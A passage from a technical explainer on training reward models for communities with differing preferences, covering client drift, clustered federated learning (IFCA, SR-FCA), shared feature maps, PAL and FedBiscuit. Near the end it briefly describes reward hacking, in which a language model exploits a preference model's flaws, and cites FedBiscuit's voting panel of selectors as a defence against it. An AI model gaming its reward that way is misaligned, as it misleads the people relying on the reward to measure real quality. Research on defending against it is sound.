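| FedAvg, ten local steps | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Best shared model | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Separate models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the drift lowers the average loss by only 0.02. The remaining 0.19 comes from disagreement, which no method of averaging can remove. The correction makes client 1 worse off, because drift had been moving the shared parameter towards that client's optimum.

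Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?*, prove a more general result. If each client's loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its optimum, the distance between the optima sets a minimum for the shared loss. They ran 13 federated methods on EMNIST, including SCAFFOLD and FedProx, and all did worse as the clients' data became less alike. In another test, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 83% on a set of language tasks when clients had similar data and 60% when their data was very different. But those tasks have agreed answers, so one model could in principle satisfy everyone. A high remaining loss is evidence of real disagreement only where the labels themselves conflict.

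A developer can separate the two causes with two comparisons on held-out pairs:

1. Compare the FedAvg model with a shared model trained without drift. If the developer may gather the data in one place, ordinary pooled training provides this model. Otherwise, SCAFFOLD or a run with one local step per round can stand in for it. The difference in average loss is the cost of drift.
2. Compare the drift-free shared model with group reward models, separately for each community and especially on contested pairs. A large gap here points to disagreement.

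The second comparison needs the group models because some loss is only noise. If two communities of equal size split 90 to 10 in opposite directions on a type of pair, the best shared model scores the two answers equally and has a loss of 0.69 in both communities. An ideal group model would still have a loss of 0.33, because a tenth of each community dissents. The difference of about 0.37 comes from disagreement between the communities. A group model trained on few labels will do worse than the ideal one, so the comparison may understate the disagreement in small communities.

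Kim and colleagues simulated 40 clients in four equal groups, with opposite tastes for elementary or PhD-level answers and for humorous or serious ones. FedAvg predicted 50.40% of the clients' choices and pooled training 50.45%, so drift barely reduced accuracy. Reward models trained on the true groups predicted 92.20%. Disagreement was clearly why the shared models failed as finished products, although averaging opposed clients did give a good starting model for later fine-tuning. FedAvg's overall accuracy also concealed large differences between groups, since the model was right about 20% of the time for one group and 80% for another.

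With 34 real workers from the Reddit TL;DR data, FedAvg was more accurate than pooled training, at 71.3% versus 64.7% for the largest of the three models tested and 60.8% versus 58.1% for the smallest. Drift evidently did little harm here. The pooled runs had all the same data, so they probably fell short of the best shared model, perhaps because of their training settings. A developer should therefore tune the pooled run carefully before using it as the reference.

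When a developer trains one model centrally on shuffled data from everyone, client drift does not arise, because every step uses the current shared model. If that model fails a community on contested pairs, SCAFFOLD has no drift to correct. But drift can arise if the developer trains a separate model for each community and then merges them by averaging their parameters, which amounts to a single round of FedAvg with very many local steps.

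## IFCA: finding groups that nobody has labelled

Kim and colleagues could train a reward model on each true group because they had created the groups themselves. With real preference data, a developer often doesn't know who belongs together, so an algorithm has to infer the groups from the labels. But sorting people requires a model for each group, and training those models requires people who are already sorted. The Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, alternates between sorting people and training the models.

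### One round of IFCA

The developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and starts k models from different random values. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends all k models to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains that model for a few steps and returns it, together with the number of the cluster it picked.
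4. For each cluster, the server averages the copies from the clients that picked it, and the next round begins.

With one cluster, IFCA is essentially FedAvg. Clients choose a cluster again in every round, so the algorithm can correct early mistakes. For a reward model, each client could be a person, with that person's preference pairs as the data and the Bradley–Terry loss as the loss.

Having to find the clusters makes IFCA less accurate when each group has few samples. In the earlier example of 100 groups in two camps, with true averages of +1 and −1 and 20 samples per group, one estimate per camp had an error of 0.01 if the developer knew the camps. IFCA instead assigns each group the estimate closer to its own sample average. Even when the two estimates are near +1 and −1, about 8% of the groups have a sample average with the wrong sign and are placed in the wrong camp. Their estimates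 are about two units off, which raises the average error over all groups to 0.34. That is better than separate estimates (0.5) or a single pool (about 1), but no better than partial pooling, which has an error of 0.33 and needs no clusters. With 100 samples per group, fewer than one group in a thousand is placed in the wrong camp, and IFCA's error is 0.005, compared with 0.09 for partial pooling.

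### Conditions for the guarantee

Ghosh and colleagues proved that IFCA finds the right models for linear regression if all clients in a cluster have exactly the same best model. Write θⱼ* for the best model of cluster j, Δ for the smallest distance between any two of these models, and σ² for the noise. Let m be the number of clients, p the share of clients in the smallest cluster, d the number of parameters, and n′ the number of examples a client uses in one step. With ρ = Δ²/σ² and constants left out of all but the first, the main conditions are:

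- **A good start:** ‖θⱼ(start) − θⱼ*‖ ≤ Δ/4, so each model begins within a quarter of the separation from its target.
- **Enough data per client:** n′ ≥ ((ρ+1)/ρ)² log m.
- **No vanishingly small cluster:** p ≥ (log m)/m, and the smallest cluster has at least d examples in total, or pmn′ ≥ d.

The separation must also be large compared with the error in estimating the models. Each round then at least halves the distance to the right models, until it reaches a small remaining error. Part of that error comes from clients in the wrong cluster. The chance that a client picks wrongly is at most proportional to

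k × exp(−c n′ (ρ/(ρ+1))²)

where c is a constant. It falls exponentially with the data per client, but depends heavily on how different the clusters are. If ρ drops from 1 to 0.1, a client needs about 30 times as many examples for the same exponent. Communities that differ only mildly are thus hard to find, although merging them also does less harm.

The condition on the start is hard to meet because nobody knows the targets in advance. In the two-camp example, Δ is 2, so one model would have to start between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other between −1.5 and −0.5. In the journal version, Ghosh, Chung and Yin (2022) relaxed the limit to (½ − α₀)Δ for any small positive α₀. With two clusters, the start then needs to be only slightly better than random, though IFCA may be slow at first. In their simulations, they counted a trial as successful if at least one of its ten random starts came close to the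 true models. A developer can similarly run IFCA several times and keep the run with the lowest held-out loss.

For a broader class of bowl-shaped losses, the bound on wrong picks falls only in proportion to 1/n′. The proofs don't cover neural networks.

### Tests on images

The original experiments used small networks and artificial groups. Ghosh and colleagues copied the MNIST collection of handwritten digits four times, rotated the copies by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and gave each client images with only one rotation. They did the same with two rotations of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. IFCA knew the correct number of clusters. The accuracies were:

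| Dataset | Clients | Images per client | IFCA | Global model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,800 | 50 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| MNIST | 2,400 | 100 | 95.1% | 88.7% | 73.7% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 200 | 95.3% | 89.7% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 | 81.5% | 77.9% | 34.0% |

IFCA sorted the clients correctly after about 30 rounds on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. But these groups were easy to tell apart, and the clients hardly disagreed. Rotating an image doesn't change its correct label, except in cases like an upside-down 6 that looks like a 9, so a larger single network might have served everyone.

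Federated EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters sorted by writer, is a harder test because it has no built-in groups. Ghosh and colleagues at first suggested that clustering might not suit it. They later trained the early layers of the network on everyone's data and used IFCA only for the last layer. Accuracy was 88.0% with two clusters and 87.9% with three, compared with 84.5% for a global model and 75.9% for separate models. When they allowed more than three clusters, the extra ones stayed empty. Clustering helped even though the groups were vague, but a third cluster did not improve accuracy. A reward model built this way would share features across groups and have separate weights for each group.

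### How many labels it takes to place a person

Suppose two reward models rank a contested pair in opposite ways, with score gaps of d and −d. The model that matches the person's label has a loss exactly d lower than the other. If all the gaps are the same size and the models agree about everything else, choosing the model with the lower loss is equivalent to taking a majority vote among the person's labels on contested pairs.

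People don't always side with their own cluster. If a person sides with it on 70% of the pairs where the models disagree, they will end up in the wrong cluster about 16% of the time with five such pairs, and about 2% of the time with 25. The next table gives the chance of misassignment for other rates of agreement, and the number of labels needed if the models disagree on one pair in ten.

| Contested pairs | Total labels | 60% agreement | 70% agreement | 80% agreement |
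|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 32% | 16% | 6% |
| 15 | 150 | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 250 | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |

At 60% agreement, a person would need about 100 contested pairs, or 1,000 labels, to bring the risk down to 2%.

If each person labels five contested pairs and agrees with their cluster 70% of the time, the cluster models predict an average of 63% of people's choices on contested pairs, compared with 50% for a shared model that scores both answers equally. But about one person in six gets the opposite cluster's model, which predicts only 30% of their choices on those pairs, so a shared model may be safer for someone with few labels.

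A developer can assign a new user to a cluster with 25 labels instead of 250 by asking about pairs on which the cluster models disagree. These pairs should cover several kinds of disagreement. Otherwise the developer may choose the cluster based on one of the user's tastes and assume the user shares the cluster's other tastes.

### Gradients, trained models and embeddings

Sattler and colleagues proposed grouping clients by their updates, whereas IFCA groups them by loss. As Ben Ali and colleagues describe the method, the server measures the cosine similarity of the updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the similarity within a cluster falls below a threshold, the server splits the cluster in two, then checks whether to split each new cluster further.

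The similarity between clients' updates depends on when they are compared. The two clients in the SCAFFOLD example had optima at 0 and 1. If the shared parameter starts at −1, both clients' updates increase it, so their similarity is 1. At the best shared value, 0.75, the updates point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. Clients' updates to a reward model may likewise look similar while the model is still learning what everyone agrees on. Researchers dispute how well cosine similarity works, but the experiments in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025) support using it, especially with algorithms that look for dense groups of clients.

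Another option is for each client to train its own model, after which the server compares the models. Comparing the parameters directly is unreliable for neural networks, partly because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, similar networks can have the same hidden units in a different order. Vardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2024), in *An Improved Federated Clustering Algorithm with Model-based Clustering*, avoid this by testing each client's model on the other's data and averaging the two losses. Their method, SR-FCA, works as follows:

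1. Every client trains a model alone, and the server links each pair of clients whose distance is below a threshold.
2. Linked clients form a cluster if there are enough of them.
3. Each cluster trains a joint model. For every parameter, the server discards the most extreme updates before averaging, which limits the damage from misplaced clients.
4. The server moves each client to the cluster with the closest model and merges clusters whose models are close. It can repeat steps 3 and 4.

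SR-FCA doesn't need k or a good starting point, and it allows members of a cluster to differ slightly. In tests by Vardhan and colleagues, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5% better than IFCA's. But the developer must choose the threshold and the minimum cluster size, and every client needs enough data to train a passable model alone. An earlier version of the paper, Harshvardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2022), *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning*, acknowledges that the guarantee on the final models is weaker than IFCA's and describes this as the tradeoff for a random start. Linking can also create chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three may end up in one cluster even if A and C disagree.

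Some recent methods compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the data. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) measures how far one client's embeddings would have to move to match another's, and groups clients whose distance is below a threshold. This does not require choosing k and takes only one comparison per pair of clients. But the paper's theory assumes that a single rule gives the right label for every client. If two communities see the same prompts and answers but label them in opposite ways, their embeddings have the same distribution and give no reason to separate them. *CLoVE* (2025) instead builds embeddings from clients' losses, which reflect the labels. It also removes IFCA's need for a near-optimal starting point.

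*Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues, 2026) compares different signals for grouping. In one task, 12 simulated base stations had to choose the best radio beam for each phone. An antenna can't tell a phone in front of it from one behind it, so the same input may need different labels at different stations, as with contested pairs. Methods that compared inputs missed this difference, and loss-based methods performed best. IFCA reached 62.9% accuracy, and a version that started with groups based on inputs and chose less rigidly by loss reached 67.7%. On Federated EMNIST, where writers differ in handwriting rather than in what counts as an "a", a method that used the inputs scored 76.6% and IFCA 66.0%. Preference data from communities with opposite values resemble the radio task more closely, which favours grouping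 by loss, although none of these tests used preference data.

### Choosing the number of clusters

A wrong k sometimes makes little difference. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026) ran IFCA with 2 to 10 clusters on four image datasets. Accuracy varied by less than one point on three of them, but on the fourth, which contains landmark photographs, it rose from 40.6% with two clusters to 45.6% with eight. FedGD, a method for reward models covered later, was also insensitive to k. But *Your Data, My Model* (2024) reports a test on artificial data with five true clusters in which IFCA, set to two, had a much larger error than a method that did not need k.

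If k is too large, the algorithm may split people who agree, which leaves each model with less data. Halving a cluster doubles the sampling variance of its estimates, but more labels can make up for that. If k is too small, people with opposite preferences must share a model, and more labels won't help. A developer with plenty of data can therefore start with a large k and merge clusters whose models rank contested pairs the same way.

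Isaksson and colleagues estimated k by finding the largest jump in the eigenvalues of a table of client similarities, which can indicate how many natural groups the table contains. Other methods replace k with a threshold, but setting the threshold is also a choice about how finely to divide people. Ben Ali and colleagues regard choosing k automatically and stably as an open problem.

The most direct way to choose k, the number of models, is to try several values and compare their accuracy on held-out pairs, starting with k = 1 in case a single model is enough. Each person's labels should be split into three parts: one to train the models, one to assign the person to a cluster, and one to measure accuracy. Using the same labels for assignment and testing favours large k, because with more models, it is more likely that one will fit a person's labels by luck. With 20 labels and five models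 that are each right 70% of the time, the best would appear about 12 points more accurate than it is if the models' errors were unrelated. Real models make many of the same errors, so the bias will be smaller. If several values of k give similar accuracy, the smallest is the natural choice, unless it makes predictions for some group much less accurate on contested pairs.

### What the clusters have in common

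The loss reflects everything that makes a person's labels easier to predict, not only their values. Suppose someone has given 250 labels, 25 of them on contested pairs. Model A shares the person's taste and model B has the opposite taste, both with score gaps of 0.85 on those pairs. If the person sides with A on 70% of them, A's expected advantage in loss is 0.34 per pair, or 8.5 in total.

Now suppose that B has learned more about the other 225 pairs, perhaps because people in its cluster ask about the same topics or write in the same language. People agree about these pairs 90% of the time, so the ideal gap is 2.2. B has learned that gap, while A has a gap of only 1. B's advantage is then 0.09 per pair, or about 20 in total. The person will probably join B's cluster and get a model that is wrong about most of the contested pairs. The resulting cluster is based on topic or language, though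 the developer wanted one based on values.

This can also reinforce itself, because a model that attracts more people gets more data and improves further. *Structured Federated Learning through Clustered Additive Modeling* (2023) describes how IFCA's clusters can become very unequal or collapse. FedBiscuit, a method for preference data covered later, keeps its clusters equal in size, but that doesn't ensure they reflect values.

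Labelling habits can produce clusters too. Two models might rank every pair identically, one with reward gaps of 2.9 and the other with gaps of 0.85. A careful annotator who follows this ranking 95% of the time has an average loss of 0.20 under the first model and 0.40 under the second. A hurried annotator who follows it only 70% of the time has losses of 0.93 and 0.61. IFCA would put the two annotators in different clusters although they prefer the same answers.

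Several checks can expose such clusters:

- **Common pairs.** Everyone labels the same set of pairs, in translation if necessary, and the developer assigns people using only the pairs in this set that the models rank differently. Differences in topic then can't decide the assignment.
- **New topics.** The developer assigns people using their labels on some topics and tests the cluster models on others. If a cluster reflects a broad value, membership should still improve predictions.
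- **Simple explanations.** The developer checks whether language, answer length or the rate of inconsistent labels predicts membership.
- **Shuffled people.** The developer exchanges labels on the same pairs between people at random and runs the algorithm again. This breaks any link between a person's labels on different pairs, so real clusters should predict much better than the shuffled ones.

### Stability across seeds and time

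Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether IFCA has found the true clusters. In *DFCA*'s (2025) experiments, IFCA found only three of the four true clusters in one or two runs out of five, yet its accuracy stayed close to the competing method's. The rule clients use to choose a model also affects stability. In the radio task, IFCA's accuracy varied by 7.4 points between runs, but by 1.1 points when Isaksson and colleagues had clients choose at random, with lower-loss models more likely to be picked.

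A developer should therefore run the algorithm with several random seeds and compare the resulting groups. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison should check whether two people who share a cluster in one run also share one in another. The adjusted Rand index summarises this agreement across all pairs. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

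To check whether assignments are stable over time, the developer can keep the cluster models fixed and assign each person twice, using labels from different months. Some people will switch clusters even if their preferences haven't changed. With two clusters and a 16% chance of misassignment each time, only 73% of people with stable preferences would land in the same cluster twice. With a 2% chance, about 96% would. If far fewer people stay in the same cluster than the misassignment rate predicts, their preferences may have changed, or the labels from each month may cover different topics. In either case, a permanent assignment would be a mistake, and a shared model with partial pooling is safer until more labels arrive.

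## Annotator groups with shared features: bias against variance

Basic IFCA trains a complete model for each cluster, so each model has to relearn what all clusters agree on. Park and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by sharing features across everyone and giving each person or cluster only a short list of its own weights. They also prove how the error depends on the number of people, labels and clusters.

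### One feature map and many short vectors

A pretrained language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of d numbers, often several thousand. A shared map, ψ, condenses these into k features, with k much smaller than d. Person i has a vector θᵢ of k weights, and the reward is the weighted sum θᵢ · ψ(answer). With the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(person i prefers A to B) = σ(θᵢ · (ψ(A) − ψ(B)))

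Suppose there are two features, accuracy and bluntness, and two groups with the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). If answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B and equally blunt, 88% of each group prefers A. If A is one unit blunter and equally accurate, 73% of the first group and 27% of the second prefer it. In a pooled model, the labels on bluntness would cancel out. With shared features, both groups' labels help the map learn what a blunt answer looks like, even though the groups have opposite preferences about it.

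The developer fits the map and all the vectors together, choosing the values that make everyone's labels as probable as possible:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(label j of person i, given ψ and θᵢ)

The learned features may not correspond to qualities we have names for. Rotating the features and everyone's vectors in the same way leaves all rewards unchanged, so one feature may mix accuracy with bluntness. Two people's vectors can therefore be compared only if they come from the same fit.

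With 100 groups and 4,096 input features, separate linear models would have 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 parameters. The shared design, with a linear map to 8 dimensions and one vector per group, would have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters in the map and 100 × 8 = 800 in the vectors. That is 33,568 in total, about a twelfth as many.

The shared design saves parameters only when there are many groups. With five groups, it has 32,808 parameters, while separate models have 20,480 in total. Its eight dimensions are also enough to reproduce any five separate models exactly, so the groups don't have to share features. A developer with five communities should therefore learn the map from the individual people in them, then fit one vector per community.

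For a new group, the developer freezes the map and fits only the vector. When choices are fairly evenly split, fitting p weights to n labels gives an error of about √(4p/n) points in score gaps. Reducing this error to half a point takes 128 labels for 8 weights and 65,536 labels for 4,096 weights. In practice, the 4,096-weight vector needs fewer labels than this, because developers usually penalise large weights. The 128 labels are enough only if the map contains the features that the group cares about.

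### The guarantee and the diversity assumption

Park and colleagues measure error as a shortfall: how much less reward the resulting language model earns, by a person's true preferences, than the best model for that person. With N people and n labels from each, and leaving out constants and small terms, the squared shortfall is at most about

k·L/(N·n) + k/n

L measures how flexible the whole family of models is. For a linear map, it grows roughly with the total number of parameters, dk + Nk. The first term reflects the error from learning the map, which everyone's labels help to reduce. The second reflects the error from learning one person's vector, which only that person's labels reduce. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times √(k/n), so even with a perfect map, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes four times as many labels from that person.

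Another factor multiplies both terms and grows when the answers people compared are unlike those the finished model will write. The guarantee also requires training the language model cautiously, by maximising its reward under the least favourable reward model that still fits the labels.

It also depends on the diversity assumption, which requires people's true vectors to spread across all k dimensions. If Θ is the table of all N people's vectors, its smallest squared singular value must be at least a constant times N/k. This value measures the total weight people place on the direction they care about least. With 100 people and two features, the value is 50, which equals N/k, if half care only about accuracy and half only about bluntness. If 99 care only about accuracy and one only about bluntness, the value is 1, and the map has to learn the bluntness feature from one person's labels.

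Without the assumption, the paper's guarantee for the average person still improves as more people join, but its guarantee for each individual does not. The error may therefore be large for a community whose concerns few others share. Newcomers face the same problem, since a frozen map can't represent a preference about something it never learned to detect. Selecting annotators for agreement, as OpenAI did, can therefore make the map less useful.

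### How many clusters to use

Training a separate language model for every person is impractical, so Park and colleagues also sort people into K clusters:

1. Learn the shared map from everyone's labels and freeze it.
2. Choose K vectors, assigning each person to the one that makes their labels most probable, so that the total log-likelihood is as high as possible.
3. Train one language model for each cluster.

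The second step uses IFCA's rule with short vectors in place of complete models. A practical version, ClusterDPO, needs no explicit reward model. It initializes K language models using the preferences of K randomly chosen people. It then repeatedly picks a few people, assigns each person to the language model that best fits their choices, and trains the models a little further.

Theorem 3.4 limits the average shortfall across people. Without constants and two smaller terms, the limit is

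[ kK·log(n/k)/n + k·L/(N·n) + D² ]^(1/4)

- **The first term is the variance.** There are K vectors with k weights each, so it grows with the number of clusters.
- **The second term is the cost of learning the shared map.** It does not depend on K.
- **The third term is the bias.** D is the average label discrepancy between a person and their cluster. It tends to fall as K rises, because people in smaller clusters can be more alike.

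Label discrepancy adapts the measure in Mansour and colleagues' limit to preference data. For a person and a cluster it is

max over reward models r of | average log P_r on the person's labels − average log P_r on the cluster's labels |

Suppose a person chooses the blunt answer 70% of the time and their cluster chooses it 40% of the time. If a reward model's score gap is g, the two averages differ by 0.3 × g. If the largest gap allowed is 3, the label discrepancy is 0.9. The discrepancy is zero when the person and the cluster have the same distribution of pairs and labels.

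Label discrepancy can reflect differences in the pairs themselves as well as in how people label them. The theory assumes that everyone's pairs come from the same distribution, but in practice one person may judge mostly easy pairs and another mostly close calls. Their label discrepancy could then be large even if they would agree on every pair.

To see why the best number of clusters lies between one and everyone, suppose that tastes spread evenly along a line, so that the average discrepancy is 1 with one cluster and 1/K with K clusters. With k = 8, the first and third terms add up to:

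| Clusters | 500 labels per person | 5,000 labels per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The best number of clusters is three with 500 labels per person and six with 5,000. If people instead fell into two uniform groups, the discrepancy would drop to zero at two clusters, and any further clusters would only add variance.

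Developers should choose K using held-out pairs, because the theorem doesn't specify its constants and is too conservative to settle the choice. Its first term divides by the number of labels from one person, although a cluster's vector is learned from all its members' labels, because the proof has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. The fourth root also means that, where the first term dominates, halving the limit takes about 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for personal vectors.

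### Tests with real annotators

Park and colleagues tested their methods on the Reddit TL;DR comparisons, using 5,373 training pairs and 1,238 validation pairs from each of the five workers who had labelled the most. They built reward models from GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). In one version they froze the whole language model and trained only a final layer, and in the other they froze the first 70% of the layers and trained the rest. They compared a pooled model with personal vectors and with two clusters, running each method three times.

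With Llama 3 and the partly trained network, both personal vectors and two clusters predicted held-out choices better than the pooled model (p < 0.006). Personal vectors worked less well on the fully frozen network, which suggests that the features of an ordinary language model need further training for this task.

This is modest support for the theory. Sharing should matter most when there are many people and few labels from each, but the experiment used five workers with more than 5,000 labels each. It included no new people and left out the cautious training step that the guarantee requires. We also can't tell from three runs whether the result would hold for five other workers.

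Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, applied the clustering idea to 21 workers from the same dataset. They trained GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while learning a vector of 16 numbers for each worker. They then put workers with similar vectors together to form two groups and trained a reward model for each group. On the 30% of the data held out for testing, the pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

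These results don't show that grouping helped. All three models did little better than guessing, whereas workers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time. The paper gives one figure for the pooled model across all workers, so the small differences could arise because one group's pairs were easier to predict. The groups may also be due to chance. The highest similarity the paper lists between two workers' 16-number vectors is 0.45, but among 21 random vectors of that length, the highest would typically be about 0.6. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they did not test a new group. Because each group had its own reward model, a new group would need enough labels to train another.

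PAL, a design described below, also gives each person a short vector, but this barely improved its accuracy on these workers' real labels. The first version of *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) compared one, five and ten typical sets of preferences, called prototypes, and reported accuracies of 59.3%, 59.7% and 59.5%. The paper's explanation is that strict instructions and the selection of workers had removed most of the disagreement. It also found little disagreement in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, where different users who labelled the same training pair agreed 94% of the time.

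### Placing new people with a few labels

The ICLR version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on new users. PAL learns K prototypes from everyone's data and represents each person as a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. A new person therefore needs only K weights, and with two protot­ypes only one of those weights is free.

The main test used a version of the Reddit TL;DR data with artificial preferences, where most users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. PAL received ten labels from each new user.

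| Method | Accuracy for users in the training data | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Earlier personalised method | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, language model trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

With 20 labels, accuracy for new users matched accuracy for users in the training data. The comparison with the earlier method overstates PAL's advantage, because the earlier method can only give new users a general profile and doesn't learn from their labels.

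Ten labels were enough because the task was unusually easy. Every pair was contested, users followed their rule without noise, and there was only one thing to learn about each user. With noisier labels and few contested pairs, reliably assigning a user to a group can take hundreds of labels, as in the calculation for IFCA.

In the first version's experiments, Chen, Rege and colleagues found that the number of labels needed to place a new user rose with the number of prototypes. In simulations with too few labels per user, personalised predictions were worse than those of a single shared model. But the gains from personalisation were large where groups really differed. When the researchers added colour filters to images and gave two simulated groups opposite colour preferences, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the shared model.

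*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on the choices of many people. Given a few comparisons by a new person, the transformer predicts that person's next choice without changing its parameters, so there is no need to fit a vector for each new person. The method assumes a known set of features that everyone shares, so it has to infer only how the person weighs them.

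A simplified transformer with one layer can provably stay wrong about some new people, however many examples it is given. It multiplies each label (+1 or −1) by the difference in features, averages the results, and converts the average into weights using a fixed matrix. When the difference is one unit, a person whose true weight is 1 produces an average of 0.46, and a person whose true weight is 3 produces 0.91. Tripling the weight only about doubles the average, because a strong preference already makes the labels nearly unanimous.

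A matrix tuned to people with weights near 1 would estimate a weight of 3 as 1.96. Suppose someone with weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for tact is choosing between one answer that is 1 unit more accurate and another that is 2.5 units more tactful. The accurate answer's true score is 0.5 higher, but the network would predict that the tactful answer scores 0.54 higher.

Sun and colleagues call adaptation from binary labels alone fundamentally impossible, but their proof does not establish this. The obstacle is the fixed conversion in this network. Park and colleagues use the same kind of labels but fit a new person's vector directly, and the upper bound on the error shrinks as labels accumulate, down to whatever error remains in the map.

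To fix this, they also record response times. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and in a standard model of decision-making, the average label divided by the average response time is proportional to the score gap. In a simulation with a new type of person, adding response times raised the simplified network's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1%, and that of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. For types like those in the training data, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.8% for the simplified network and from 92.5% to 90.5% for GPT-2.

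A second test used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods, and treated some of the participants as a new group. GPT-2's accuracy for this group was:

| Examples from the new group | Labels only | Labels and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This took more data than the sixteen examples. Participants had first rated every food from −10 to 10, and the features came from their own ratings, so the examples were needed only to infer how each person combined two ratings into one choice. Response times would also be harder to interpret when people compare language model answers, because the time someone takes to choose between two long answers depends largely on how fast they read.

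### When a group needs its own features

A vector is enough when a group cares about the same properties of answers as other people, and differs only in how much each property counts or whether it counts for or against an answer.

A shared feature map is not enough when it lacks something the group cares about. The map may have missed it because few people in the training data cared about it, a failure the diversity assumption rules out. What a feature means to a group may also depend on the situation. If a group wants blunt answers about medicine and tactful ones about its members' poetry, a single weight on bluntness will average out near zero. One version of PAL handles some of these cases by letting the prototypes depend on the prompt.

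Restrictions on the weights can cause a similar failure. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a design much like Park and colleagues', with several shared reward functions and a set of weights for each user. As in PAL, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If every shared function scores blunt answers above tactful ones, every possible mixture does too, so a group that prefers tact can't get a suitable model, however many labels it provides. Park and colleagues allow negative weights, which avoids this problem.

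Learning a missing feature from one group's labels takes a lot of data. In the linear example, one new feature has 4,096 parameters, as many as a complete separate model. The group needs to supply fewer labels if the developer recruits more people who care about the same thing and retrains the shared map on their labels too. If the group can say what is missing, for instance a formal style of address, the developer can measure that property directly and give it a single weight.

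Bose and colleagues describe several ways to learn the shared functions, depending on the task and the amount of data. A developer can train a linear layer on top of a frozen network, use a small neural network instead of the linear layer, or also adjust the earlier layers with LoRA adapters. Training more than the last layer gave better results in the experiments by Park and colleagues and in those on PAL. In the test on summary length, training the language model raised PAL's accuracy for new users by 17 percentage points. But everyone shared the trained layers in both experiments, so the gains are evidence for improving the common features, not for giving each group its own.

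A developer can diagnose a group's problem by fitting its vector on 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels and measuring accuracy on held-out contested pairs each time. If accuracy is still rising at 400 labels, the group needs more labels. If it levels off well below the rate at which members of the group agree with one another, the map probably lacks a feature. The next step is then to retrain the shared map with the group's labels included, giving them extra weight if the group is small. Separate features are worthwhile only if layers trained on the group's own labels still predict its contested pairs better than the retrained map does.

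## FedBiscuit: several selectors against one

Clusters can also be useful to a developer who intends to release only one language model for all communities. In FedBiscuit, Wu and colleagues train several preference models on different clusters of clients, then use the models' votes to decide which answers the language model should learn to prefer. They compare this method with FedBis, in which all clients train one preference model together.

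### FedBis: one selector

Both methods replace the reward model with a binary selector, which reads a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". Wu and colleagues chose selectors because training them takes less computation, which matters when training runs on clients' devices. Each client shows the selector every pair of answers in both orders so it doesn't learn to favour whichever comes first.

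FedBis has three steps:

1. The clients train one selector with FedAvg, each using its own preference pairs.
2. The language model writes several answers to prompts that the server holds, and the selector picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The server trains the language model on these picks with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

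The language model thus never sees the clients' pairs. It learns from the selector's predictions of what clients would prefer.

### FedBiscuit: equal clusters and a vote

FedBiscuit trains several selectors, always an odd number so that a vote can't tie. It changes the procedure as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** Each selector in turn trains for 50 rounds on random samples of all the clients. The selectors come out slightly different because their samples differ.
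2. **Regrouping.** Every client computes each selector's loss on some held-out pairs of its own and joins the selector with the lowest loss, much as in IFCA. This happens again every 50 or 100 rounds.
3. **Balancing.** If too many clients choose one selector, the server caps that cluster and moves the rest to their next-best selectors, until cluster sizes differ by at most one.
4. **Training.** Each cluster trains its own selector until the next regrouping.
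5. **Voting.** The selectors label the server's pairs by majority vote, and the server trains one language model on the result.

Besides faster training within clusters, Wu and colleagues want the panel to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit a preference model's flaws without writing better answers. Several selectors should be harder to fool than one. Keeping the clusters equal in size protects the panel, because a selector with no clients, or only a few unusual ones, would still have a full vote.

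### The summary test

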